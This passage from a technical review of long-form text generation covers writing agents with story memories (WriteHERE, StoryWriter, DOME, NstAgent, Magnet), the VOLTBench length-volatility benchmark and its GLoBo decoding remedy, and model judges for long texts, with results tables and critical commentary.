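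CALIF might also need adjusting. The later parts of a long text tend to be easier to predict, so a good 10,000-word answer could score above the upper limit and get a reward of 0, especially if the original model's unconstrained answer was only a page long.

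## From 2025: writing agents that revise their plans and track the story

While some researchers trained models to write longer texts, others kept improving task decomposition, which leaves the model unchanged. Many of the newer systems, often called writing agents, use the results of earlier calls to the model to decide what to do next. Re3, DOC and AgentWrite, by contrast, completed an outline before writing any of the text.

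An outline written in advance can't include details that the model invents later. Suppose the outline for chapter 3 says only that a doctor examines the victim, and the model makes the doctor left-handed when it writes the chapter. The outline for chapter 20 doesn't mention this, so a model given only the outline may have the doctor sign a form with her right hand. A fixed outline also doesn't change when the draft departs from it. If chapter 3 reveals who the murderer is, the plan for chapter 20 still builds up to the revelation.

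AgentWrite deals with the first problem by including all the earlier text in every call, but rereading it takes more computation as the text grows, and models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long input. More recent agents plan as they write, keep a shorter memory of the story, or do both.

### WriteHERE: planning and writing in turn

*Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes WriteHERE, an agent released in March 2025 that has no separate outlining stage. WriteHERE classifies each task as retrieval (looking up information), reasoning (making decisions, such as what a character wants) or writing (producing text). If a task is too big for one step, it divides the task into subtasks, each with its own type, and can divide those again.

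In one example, a user wants a 5,000-word story about a weekend in a mountain cabin, where an encounter with a bear turns out to be a dream. The first plan has three reasoning tasks, for the characters, the setting and the plot, and one writing task for the whole story. WriteHERE splits the writing task into sections of 1,200, 1,500, 1,300, 500 and 500 words. It then splits the second section into three scenes of 500 words, each with a reasoning task before it.

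A dependency graph determines the order of the tasks by linking each one to the tasks that have to finish before it:

1. A task is active if it is ready to run, suspended if it is waiting for other tasks (including its own subtasks), and silent once it is finished.
2. The program picks the active task nearest the top of the plan.
3. It either carries out that task or divides it, and then updates the graph.
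4. It repeats this until every task is silent.

Planning and writing alternate, so plans for later scenes can take account of text already written. To prevent dead ends, a reasoning task must follow each series of searches to summarise the results, and the last subtask of any writing task must itself be a writing task.

Xiong and colleagues tested WriteHERE on fiction prompts from *Agents' Room* (2024), which describes an earlier system with separate planning and writing agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared pairs of stories, each about 2,000 words long, and the researchers converted the results into a score for each method.

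| Method | With GPT-4o | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Agents' Room | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| WriteHERE | 2.14 | 2.85 |
| WriteHERE, whole plan made in one step | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| WriteHERE, no task types | 0.72 | 0.51 |

The ratio of two methods' scores in a column gives the odds that one beats the other when the judge doesn't call a tie. Excluding ties, WriteHERE would win about 71% of comparisons with Agents' Room when both use GPT-4o, and 80% when both use Claude. Without task types, WriteHERE scored lower than Agents' Room, perhaps because the types make the system design a scene before writing it.

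At 2,000 words, the two systems were about equal on more than half of 60 prompts suited to longer stories, but WriteHERE's lead grew at 4,000 and 8,000 words. Xiong and colleagues did not test greater lengths or have people rate the stories.

In the cabin story, the model repeats images, a weakness that a better plan wouldn't fix because WriteHERE's plan already kept the events distinct. The room "performed a lazy spin" at dinner and again at bedtime, and shadows reach out "like grasping fingers" in two scenes.

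For research reports, WriteHERE adds web searches. OpenAI's o1-preview gave reports on 100 topics four grades, each out of 5. With GPT-4o, WriteHERE scored 4.79 for depth, compared with 4.30 for STORM, an earlier system that writes from a fixed outline. With the same search tools but no recursive planning, WriteHERE scored only 3.74, so the planning made a large difference. It may matter less for reasoning models. Removing the planning lowered the novelty score by 0.34 points with GPT-4o, but by only 0.08 with DeepSeek-R1. None of the four grades covers factual accuracy, which is a serious gap for reports.

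Even with a plan, a system's designers must choose how much earlier material to include in each call. *WebWeaver* (2025), which describes another agent for research reports, compared giving the model all the collected evidence at every step with giving it only the evidence for the current section. The version that received only the current section's evidence had written more text in total by the sixth step. A story is harder to divide this way because a chapter may depend on a detail from almost anywhere before it.

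### Rolling summaries

The simplest memory is a rolling summary. After each chapter, the model updates the summary to include the new chapter, and the next call receives this summary instead of the full text. RecurrentGPT kept such a summary in 2023, alongside its stored passages.

*StoryWriter* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) first plans a series of events, each with a time, a place and characters. It then divides them into smaller events and spreads the smaller events across the chapters, not always in chronological order. Before writing each small event, it condenses the story so far to what is relevant to that event. Another step rewrites passages that stray from the plan.

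With GPT-4o mini, StoryWriter's stories averaged 8,081 words, and human raters gave them 4.2 out of 5 overall. Agents' Room scored 3.8 with stories of about 3,100 words. StoryWriter's largest leads were in complexity (4.8 against 4.0) and creativity (4.3 against 3.7), but its coherence score was slightly lower (4.3 against 4.4).

The condensed history may not have made the stories more coherent. When Xia and colleagues removed it, GPT-4o's coherence score rose from 4.4 to 4.6, while complexity fell from 4.6 to 3.9. At 8,000 words, the stories may have been short enough for the model to use the full text.

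Summaries get riskier as stories get longer, because each rewrite can lose or change a fact. Wan and Chen traced one such error through a 20,000-word fantasy written with rolling summaries. The hero's prophecy-stone sings in two early chapters. In later summaries it pulses and hums, and in one it "has never sung for him". The next chapter describes the stone as singing for the first time since an event before the two early chapters. The summary was 2,644 words long, so the error came from repeated paraphrasing rather than a lack of space.

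### DOME: a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores separate facts instead of prose. *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes DOME, a system whose knowledge graph entries each have a subject, an action, an object and a chapter number, such as (Anna, hides, the letter, 3). The model extracts entries from every sentence it writes. Before the next passage, the program finds entries about the people and things in the plan, and the model picks the most relevant ones.

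DOME also plans as it writes. It starts with a rough outline in five stages, from exposition to resolution, and expands each stage into three detailed points only when it reaches that stage. This lets it adapt the points to the story so far while keeping the rough outline fixed.

Wang and colleagues generated 20 stories averaging about 7,100 words with Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Human raters ranked DOME above Re3 and DOC on every measure. An automatic check found conflicts in 0.56% of the graph's entries, compared with 4.52% for a version without the memory. But that version was given only the last two rounds of its conversation with the model, so it lacked most of the story. The check also compares graph entries, the same form in which DOME stores its memory, and may miss contradictions that the entries don't capture.

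DOME is slow, taking about 200 calls and four hours to write a 7,000-word story, according to Wang and colleagues. An adapted version run by Wan and Chen needed about 3,500 calls for 10,000 words. Neither paper explains the gap, but the second figure includes separate calls for individual graph entries, which increase in number as the graph grows.

### NstAgent: a record that the model edits

Wan and Chen's own system, NstAgent (September 2026), keeps a structured record that the model edits after each chapter. It requires no training and, unlike WriteHERE and DOME, never revises its outline.

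A planning stage writes a premise of about 300 words and then an outline that gives each chapter a title, a description and a target word count. For longer stories, it also writes a synopsis and divides the plot into acts. A 10,000-word story has about 10 chapters and a 100,000-word one about 40. The program then freezes the outline and starts a record with three parts:

- **Characters:** each character's current location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
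- **Past events:** things that have happened, may matter later and aren't already in the outline.
- **Open promises:** whatever the story still owes the reader, such as an unexplained clue or a confrontation that it has set up.

For each new chapter, the model receives the user's request, the whole outline, the record and the chapter's description, but none of the earlier chapters. It can check their exact wording with two tools. The read tool returns a whole chapter, up to three times per new chapter. The search tool, available up to five times, looks for given words and returns the eight best matches, each with the sentences around it. A third tool, correct, can replace a passage in any chapter to fix a factual error, but not to polish the style.

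When the model submits a chapter, the program counts the words. If the count is more than 20% above or below the target, the program rejects the draft, reports the actual count and has the model try again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed an average of 81 attempts for the 40 chapters of a 100,000-word story, while GPT-5.6 Luna needed 44. This check lets a model that is bad at following length instructions produce a book of about the right length.

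### One chapter's update

After the program accepts a chapter, the model submits one update with four lists: characters to add or replace, past events to add, promises to add, and promises the chapter has fulfilled. Any list can be empty.

Suppose that in chapter 7 of a mystery, Ines searches her late father's boat and finds a locked box. She also learns that her brother Tom wrote the unsigned letter she received in chapter 2. The outline mentions the letter but not the box. The update would change the record like this:

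| Part of the record | Before chapter 7 | Change | After chapter 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Ines: at home, trusts Tom, has the letter | Replace Ines's entry | Ines: at the harbour, distrusts Tom, has the letter and the box |
| Past events | Tom lied about selling the boat | Add the discovery of the box | Tom lied about selling the boat; Ines found a locked box on it |
| Open promises | Reveal who wrote the letter | Add the box, remove the letter | Reveal what is in the box |

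The call for chapter 8 includes the last column. Every event and promise has a fixed label, so the model can change one entry without rewriting the others. The box also stays on the list of promises until it is opened in the story, whereas a rolling summary could lose it whenever the summary is rewritten.

NstAgent wrote its own version of the prophecy-stone story from the same outline. It recorded each time the stone sang as a separate event, so the later chapters had the correct history. The judge found one contradiction in the last seven chapters of this version, compared with ten in the last eight chapters of the version written with rolling summaries.

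### Results at 10,000 words

Wan and Chen measured consistency error density (CED), the number of contradictions that a model judge reports per 10,000 words. They graded writing quality from 1 to 10 using WritingBench's method. The direct method and the two older systems each had to produce a story within 20% of the target length. The calls and costs in the table are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | DeepSeek: CED | DeepSeek: quality | Luna: CED | Luna: quality | Calls | Cost |
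|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole story | 9.29 | 8.71 | 7.96 | 9.23 | 2 | $0.02 |
| DOME | 16.77 | 4.87 | 11.42 | 6.95 | 3,501 | $0.76 |
| StoryWriter | 11.80 | 7.35 | 7.68 | 8.41 | 26 | $0.07 |
| Rolling summary | 9.17 | 8.95 | 6.65 | 9.23 | 40 | $0.19 |
| NstAgent | 6.39 | 9.00 | 6.83 | 9.26 | 68 | $0.17 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent clearly had the fewest contradictions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger model, the difference between NstAgent and rolling summaries was only 0.17, well within chance. At this length, a strong model can apparently keep most of what matters in an ordinary summary.

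Surprisingly, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME and StoryWriter produced stories with more contradictions and lower quality than those written in one call. The original tests used much weaker models, which gained more from having the work divided. But Wan and Chen adapted both systems and ran DOME on only 20 of their 100 prompts, so these results may not fully reflect the original designs.

### From 10,000 to 100,000 words

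For stories longer than 10,000 words, Wan and Chen compared NstAgent only with rolling summaries, using the same outlines for both. The judge mainly looked for errors in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story, checking that part against everything before it. The table gives the CED.

| Target length (words) | DeepSeek: summary | DeepSeek: NstAgent | Luna: summary | Luna: NstAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
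| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.70 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent's advantage grew from nothing at 10,000 words to 2.15 fewer contradictions per 10,000 words at 100,000. The 100,000-word tests used only 50 of the prompts, but the pattern was similar when Wan and Chen recalculated the results at every length using only those 50.

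At 100,000 words, NstAgent also scored higher than rolling summaries on writing quality, with 9.20 versus 8.96 using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.24 versus 9.06 using GPT-5.6 Luna.

A 100,000-word story shows how the gap arises. It is about a videotape that plants false memories in people born after 1990, so birth dates determine who is in danger. In the version written with rolling summaries, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961, a later summary changes this to "approximately 1963", and near the end she gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. In NstAgent's version, she says she was born in 1969, and her entry in the record still gives that year near the end.

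The stories still contain many contradictions. If the last 10,000 words are typical, a CED of 7.2 means about 72 reported contradictions in a 100,000-word novel. The real number is probably lower because the judge often counts one mistake several times. Wan and Chen also report a stricter measure, which counts each type of error at most once per story. On that measure, NstAgent's lead with GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words (4.89 against 5.77) wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

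The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is from the same family as one of the two writing models and may have favoured that model's text. This shouldn't affect the comparison between NstAgent and rolling summaries much, because both used the same writing model, and NstAgent also did better with the unrelated GPT-5.6 Luna. A bigger limitation is that no people rated the stories, so we don't know whether readers would notice the difference or want to finish either book.

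### How much the record helps, and what it costs

To separate the effects of the record and the tools, Wan and Chen removed each in turn from NstAgent, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 20,000-word stories.

| Version | CED | Quality | Reads and searches per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NstAgent | 8.35 | 9.14 | 31.4 |
| Without the record | 9.40 | 9.05 | 52.9 |
| Without the read, search and correct tools | 9.79 | 8.98 | none |
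| Rolling summary | 10.92 | 8.99 | none |

The tools and the record both helped, the tools at least as much. Without the record, the model looked up earlier text far more often but still left more plot threads unfinished. That makes sense, because it can search for a fact it needs but is unlikely to search for a plot thread it has forgotten. GPT-5.6 Luna used the tools much less, so its gains probably came mostly from the record.

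A 100,000-word story cost about $1.32 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, slightly less than the $1.39 for rolling summaries. The cost per 10,000 words stayed between 13 and 17 cents at every length. These prices depend on caching, which makes repeated input much cheaper. Without it, the 100,000-word story would cost $2.28.

NstAgent's record reduces how much it has to re-read, but at 100,000 words it still uses more input tokens than AgentWrite would. For one 110,700-word story, the final record was about 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length. However, NstAgent makes six or seven calls per chapter, and each includes the outline and the record, so a 100,000-word story required 7.5 million input tokens. If AgentWrite wrote 40 chapters of 2,500 words in one call each, it would re-read 1.95 million words, or 2.4 to 3.3 million tokens by Google's ratio, though its re-reading grows faster with length.

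Wan and Chen didn't test a version that receives all the earlier chapters, even though 100,000 words would easily fit in a million-token context window. Their study shows that a structured record works better than a rolling summary in long stories, but not that it works better than re-reading the whole story.

### When the record is wrong

The record preserves mistakes as well as facts. In a 10,000-word horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, a bishop is called Armitage in the first chapter and Haldane four chapters later. The update recorded the new name, and the later chapters used it. The judge found 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the version that used rolling summaries.

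NstAgent doesn't compare new entries with earlier chapters unless the model initiates the check. The `correct` tool could have fixed the bishop's name, but the models used it only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average. Wan and Chen suggest adding a step that checks each new entry against the text.

Training may also help a model keep a better record. Wan and Chen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on one chapter at a time. Half the reward depended on the chapter's consistency and quality, and half on how accurately the model updated the record. Chapters of the wrong length received no reward. After 48 steps, the CED of the model's 10,000-word stories had fallen from 15.6 to 12.1. This was a single run tested on 20 prompts, and the score got slightly worse before it improved.

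### Separate beliefs and changing goals

A record can also be correct about the world and still mislead the writer. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) gives the example of Leo, who leaves a key in a drawer. While he is away, Mara moves it into a hollow book. If the memory holds only the key's current location, the next passage may have Leo walk straight to the book. The paper's system, NarraWorld, stores what each character believes separately from what is true, so Leo checks the drawer first. NstAgent also records what characters know, but as part of a general description of each character.

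NarraWorld had a CED of 0.19, and the next best memory system in the same test had 0.39. Both figures are far lower than Wan and Chen's, but the two studies used different writing models and judging procedures, so the difference doesn't show that NarraWorld is more consistent than NstAgent.

Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, provide separate evidence that a structured record helps. Their system, Magnet, has no outline. At each step, a model proposes an action for every character, a second model checks the proposals, and a third picks some of them and writes the next paragraph. The program then updates a shared list of facts. Two model judges marked an average of 84 problems per 20-page story, and 117 when the researchers removed the updates to that list. Each average covers only five stories.

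Magnet also had fewer marked problems than StoryWriter in 100-page stories (86 against 106), but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Magnet's prose, while StoryWriter used GPT-5.4. Magnet is expensive, at about $30 for a story of 50,000 to 60,000 words.

Magnet did less well when the judges scored complete 100-page stories. It averaged 80.0 out of 100, behind both a single model used on its own (81.5) and StoryBox, another multi-agent system (86.2). This may be because Magnet works without an outline. It replaces any goal that the characters haven't reached within 15 steps, and every 40 steps it moves the story to a new kind of conflict, for example from work to family. These rules keep the plot moving, but nothing steers it toward a planned ending.

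## 2026: repeated runs show unstable length and forgotten constraints

Most of the studies described so far measured one answer to each request. But a user who asks twice for the same 20,000-word story may get 9,000 words the first time and 2,000 the second, and an average over many requests hides this difference. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduced VOLTBench, a test that sends the same request several times and measures length volatility, or how much the length of the answers varies between runs.

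### Several answers to the same request

Each VOLTBench request is for a text with a set number of sections, from 5 to 500. A section can be a chapter of a novel, a day in a diary, a round of customer-service dialogue or a floor of a building. Other tasks require structured output, such as Python functions or mathematical formulas. At about 200 words per section, the writing tasks call for 1,000 to 100,000 words. They also include an instruction not to stop until every section is complete.

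He and colleagues set the number of runs at five. From the mean length μ and the standard deviation σ of those runs, they compute

length variation = σ / μ

length accuracy = 100 × max(0, 1 − |μ − target| / target)

Suppose five answers have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 words. The mean is 6,000 and the standard deviation about 2,830, so the variation is 47%. If the target was 20,000 words, the accuracy is 30. If the target was 6,000 words, the accuracy is a perfect 100, although four of the five answers missed it by a third or more, so both accuracy and variation are needed to judge length control.

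A model whose output length varies little can still fail in the same way every time. In a side test on requests from HelloBench, one model averaged 870 words when the target was 2,000 and 913 when it was 16,000, with a standard deviation below 180 words in both cases.

### Longer requests, shorter answers

The table shows the results for a story with 100 chapters, or about 20,000 words.

| Model | Average words | Length variation | Average chapters written |
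|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 350 | 26.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2.0 |

LongWriter-8B, trained on long answers, wrote the most by far, but its length was also among the least predictable, with variation ranging from 20% to 76% across the seven story lengths. He and colleagues found that the unstable runs mostly ended early or fell into repetitive loops, rather than telling the story in different ways.

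These percentages are rough, because a standard deviation based on only a few runs could easily be far from the true value. An average of 4.33 or 20.67 chapters is possible with three runs but not five, and several of LongWriter's averages fit four.

Many models wrote less when asked to write more. DeepSeek-R1 completed all the chapters of a 20-chapter story, but only 3 of a 50-chapter one. GPT-4o mini averaged 42 chapters when asked for 50, but 7 when asked for 100. DeepSeek-V3 completed all 50 chapters, but they averaged 38 words each, so counting chapters alone would wrongly suggest that it succeeded.

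When asked for 500 chapters, LongWriter-8B wrote an average of 50,604 words but only about 17 chapters. According to He and colleagues, it often reaches such lengths through meaningless repetition.

Results depended heavily on the task. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 445 words for the 100-chapter story and 6,999 for a 100-day diary. Models tended to write longer and more consistent answers when the output was structured. On the request for 100 Python functions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.8% accuracy. He and colleagues dismiss that score because the model wrote only ten sections, but those sections appear to belong to the story. They define accuracy as correct sections divided by required ones, so ten functions out of 100 could score at most 10%. A long list of short, separate items is apparently much easier to finish than a long story.

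### Constraints on individual sections

VOLTBench also attaches constraints to randomly chosen sections. A section may have to begin with a given letter, include a given keyword or follow a given theme.

Most models met these constraints in texts of up to 50 sections. Beyond 100 sections, the number of correct sections stopped rising, even though longer requests contained more constrained sections. In the 500-section test, no model got more than 40 of the 100 constrained sections right, and Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B got fewer right than in the 200-section test. LongWriter-8B failed at every length, so training on long answers evidently didn't teach it to follow instructions about particular sections.

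Sections that a model never wrote also count as failures, and most models stopped long before section 500, so we can't conclude that the models forgot at least 60 constraints. The share of constraints met in the sections they did write would separate forgetting from stopping early, but He and colleagues report only the total.

*LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) had already tested instructions tied to particular points in a text, such as the diary entries about a farmers' market that the LongDPO researchers used. It asked for texts of up to about 32,000 tokens and likewise found that models had more trouble as texts got longer.

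### Stopping early and skipping sections

In one of VOLTBench's published examples, Qwen2.5-7B was supposed to write 40 sections. It wrote two short chapters of a fantasy story and part of a third, then switched to the user's voice, asked for more details about the creatures, and stopped. In other cases, a model ended with a phrase like "I hope these sections are helpful." Both endings resemble a chat, where one side writes a short message and waits for the other to reply.

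In another example, the model wrote chapters 1 to 10, jumped to chapter 40, and added the marker for a finished document. In a third, the first 18 chapters were normal, but by chapter 21 the text had become an endless list of phrases such as "greatly esteemed" and "highly revered".

He and colleagues say that the first two requests asked for a diary and the model ignored this. However, both outputs begin with the title line from their story prompt, so the researchers probably paired the outputs with the wrong request.

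*LIFEBench* found similar behaviour in 26 models. Refusals and premature endings became much more common when the target exceeded 4,096 words, and affected more than 10% of answers on average at 8,192 words. No model consistently scored above 40 out of 100 at these lengths.

LIFEBench also had models state the word count of what they had just written. In the examples it highlights, models asked for long texts wrote too little and overestimated how much they had written. GLM-4-9B-chat repeated the number in the request. A model that can't tell how much it has written can't reliably stop at the right length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes drafted an answer in its reasoning, counted the words and revised it, but this helped only with short texts.

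*LARFT* reports LIFEBench results only for targets below 4,000 words because its base models had limited output length. Its longer targets come from LongBench-Write.

### What attention shows before a failure

For each new token, a model's attention mechanism assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. He and colleagues identified the tokens in the request that state its constraints and tracked

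constraint attention = average weight on those tokens, across all layers and attention heads

where layers and attention heads are parts of the model that each compute their own weights. When a model was writing sections normally, this number rose sharply at the start of each one.

The pattern changed before or during failures. In a 40-section diary by Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks continued for about 1,500 tokens, then disappeared, and the model wrote repetitive text. Qwen2.5-7B had an unusually large peak around token 750, just before the model jumped to the last section.

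He and colleagues call the traces correlational, so they don't establish that the models failed because they stopped attending to the request. A model probably has to attend to the request to write the next heading, so the peaks would disappear once it stopped writing headings, whatever made it stop. Average attention to the request also tends to fall as the text grows, since more tokens share the same total weight. The failures could also come from a lack of long training examples or difficulty with positions far into a text.

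One of their explanations for early stopping is that the request drops out of the context window. That can't explain most of these cases, because the models often stopped after only a few hundred words.

An experiment could settle the direction of cause and effect by artificially raising the model's attention to the request, changing nothing else, and checking whether the model then finishes.

Random sampling is a less likely explanation. He et al. ran Qwen2.5-7B 20 times on a 50-section request at three levels of randomness. Even with almost no randomness, the model stopped after about 1,300 words. More randomness made repetitive loops more common, but the average length stayed far below the target.

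### GLoBo: forcing the next section

GLoBo, the remedy that He and colleagues propose, needs no training. While the model writes, GLoBo changes some of the scores, called logits, that determine each token's probability:

1. When a section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for a full stop or a line break. It then adds a large bonus to the tokens of the next section's title, such as "Chapter 8".
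2. If no pause comes within a grace period of, for example, 100 tokens, it adds the bonus anyway.
3. Until the last section, it sets the end token's score to minus infinity, so the software can't pick it.
4. It blocks closing phrases such as "I hope these" in the same way.

This slows writing by about 11% and requires access to the scores, which are easy to get from open-weight models but not from most commercial services.

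In 2024, Quan and colleagues found that blocking the end token lowered quality, and Bai and colleagues found that it produced repeated words and emojis. GLoBo probably does better because it supplies a heading. A model that can't stop after finishing a scene has no obvious way to continue, but a heading like "Chapter 8" prompts it to write another chapter. In the 100-chapter test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 4,470 words under a simpler rule that only enforced length limits, and 15,651 with GLoBo.

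### What the headline gains compare

GLoBo's average length is 148% higher than LongWriter-8B's, and its volatility is 69% lower. In the paper's abstract, both figures are incorrectly described as improvements over the base model.

| 100-chapter story | Average words | Length variation |
|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untreated | 445 | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo | 15,651 | 14.0% |

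The text was 35 times as long as the untreated Qwen2.5-7B's, but the variation fell by less than a fifth. The abstract therefore understates the gain in length and greatly overstates the gain in stability. Similarly, He and colleagues contrast GLoBo's 100% accuracy on Python functions with LongWriter's 32.6%, although the untreated model already scored 99.8%.

GLoBo also wrote only 88 of the 100 chapters, and 327 of 500 in the longest test. Its rules should prevent this, because they block the end token until the last section. A cap on output may have cut the texts off, but He and colleagues don't explain the shortfall.

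Some of their other results conflict. Without GLoBo, Llama-3.1-8B has a length accuracy of 1.7% on the 100-section task in the main results but 48.3% in a table showing that GLoBo works on other models. With GLoBo it reached 77.2%, which is a large gain over either figure, but the size of the gain is unclear.

When asked for a 20,000-word novel without set chapters, the untreated Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24,068 words, while LongWriter-8B averaged 502. This reverses their order in the chapter test, and LongWriter's figure is far below the 10,000 to 20,000 words that Bai and colleagues measured. If the numbers are right, the wording of a request can matter more than the choice of model. On this task, GLoBo brought the average closer to the target, at 19,406 words, and reduced the variation from 30% to 12%.

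### Does forced length count as ability?

With GLoBo, the software counts the words, keeps track of the chapter number and decides when the text may end. We can therefore learn little about the model from a high score for length or number of chapters. To assess the model, we have to look at what it wrote under the headings it was given.

A model judge gave Qwen2.5-7B's stories the same average grade, 86.7%, with and without GLoBo, even though the stories written with GLoBo were much longer. GLoBo also cut the share of repeated three-word sequences from 69% to 4%. Three annotators, who didn't know which model had written which text, gave GLoBo 8.2 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 7.0 for the untreated model, 6.5 for LongWriter-8B and 8.7 for DeepSeek-R1. So the small model could write much longer text of acceptable quality than it did by default, which fits the earlier finding that a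 few hundred training examples are enough to bring out longer answers.

However, a hundred chapters of about 180 words each are closer to a series of short scenes than to a novel, and the model can start afresh at each heading. He and colleagues didn't count contradictions between chapters or check whether the plot advanced, so a story could score well on their measures even if a character who died in chapter 5 reappeared in chapter 80.

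GLoBo can also work without set sections by using the requested length to place checkpoints every 300 to 500 tokens. On LongBench-Write requests for 4,000 words or more, Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo scored 89.9 for length and 86.8 for quality, compared with 90.3 and 81.6 for LongWriter-9B after DPO. Without a score for Qwen2.5-7B without GLoBo, it isn't clear how much of this quality comes from GLoBo.

A model that writes 15,000 words only with GLoBo hasn't learned to follow a request for that length, and without GLoBo it will go back to writing 445. For someone who just needs a long text, it makes no difference whether the model or the software does the counting. NstAgent also relies on a program to reject chapters of the wrong length.

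### Newer models

Most of the models in VOLTBench date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones write much more. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), a test aimed at stories of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 words, GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, compared with 1,241 for GPT-4o. Other 2025 models wrote much shorter stories, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 5,091 words and Grok-4 at 2,765.

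A model that writes longer texts can still miss the requested length. *StoryScope* (2026) gave five models more than 10,000 story prompts, each with an approximate word count. The targets averaged 6,242 words.

| Model | Average words | Average error | Stories within 10% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | 16.6% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | 36.9% | 19.4% |
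| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | 39.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | 40.2% | 9.6% |

GPT-5.4's average story length was close to the average target, but it had the largest errors. It probably wrote stories of similar length regardless of the requested length, overshooting short targets and undershooting long ones. The other three low scorers wrote about half the requested length.

In Wan and Chen's one-call test from September 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the 10,000-word target on 21% of its first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%. If retries had succeeded at the same 21% rate, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have needed almost five calls per accepted story, but it averaged only 1.9. The model may have done better after learning that its first draft was the wrong length, or the average may leave out prompts on which it never succeeded.

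The newest models have been tested mainly on shorter texts, where some now write too much. *MA-Bench* (October 2026), a test of operational planning, capped briefs at 3,000 words. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,239 words and exceeded the cap in all 30 of its briefs, Claude Opus 5 in 27 of 30, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 39 of 50.

GPT-6 Astra kept all 50 of its briefs under the 3,000-word cap. They ranged from 2,146 to 2,504 words, all within about 8% of their average. Without the cap, it averaged 7,084 words, so it clearly adjusts its length when given a limit. Its lengths were much more consistent than those of the models in VOLTBench, though keeping a brief under 3,000 words is much easier than writing a story of exactly 20,000.

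## Judging long texts: human raters, model judges and reward models

A person needs hours to judge the quality of a novel, so most studies of long texts use model judges. Suri tested three of them in 2024. These models and three human annotators checked 30 texts by the Suri SFT model and marked each constraint as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The table compares each model's verdicts with the annotators' majority verdict.

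| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 39% | 24% | 13% |
| "Satisfied" against "partially" | 22% | 63% | 1% |
| "Partially" against "not satisfied" | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| "Satisfied" against "not satisfied" | 16% | 7% | 45% |
| Model refused to answer | 0% | 0% | 39% |

GPT-4o agreed with the annotators most often and Claude made fewer serious errors, but none of the three judges did well. In Suri's main evaluation, annotators marked 67% of the SFT model's constraints as satisfied, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would probably have agreed with them more often than any of the three. However, Suri's annotators disagreed with one another, so even an excellent judge might not have matched the majority closely.

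Long texts are hard to grade partly because so many details have to fit together. A story that states 100 facts has 4,950 pairs of facts that could contradict each other, and one that states 1,000 has 499,500. A reader has to remember the details that will matter later without knowing which ones they are. Two careful readers may also disagree about how much a lively style makes up for a broken plot.

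Random errors do limited harm in an evaluation because they tend to cancel out over many texts. But a judge that consistently overrates long, well-organised texts will rank the methods that produce them too high, however many texts it grades. Consistent errors do more harm in training, because the model learns to write whatever the reward model overrates, as LongWriter-Zero did with its stock phrases.

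### Model judges in 2026

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 1,944 cases with expert verdicts. The texts in their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, average 9,250 tokens, compared with 94 to 446 in seven earlier benchmarks for judges.

They tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without thinking, for a total of eight judges. Each judge received the original request alone, with a rubric (a list of grading criteria), with a reference such as an expert's report, or with both. In most tasks, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge and the experts preferred the same text. The table gives averages over the eight judges.

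| Task | Average length (tokens) | Request alone | With rubric | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 18,013 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports, original layout | 10,131 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 28,758 | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 28,758 | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 58% | 58% | not tested |
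| Medical reviews | 4,764 | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Checking the final answer of a long analysis | 3,053 | 55% | 55% | 82% |

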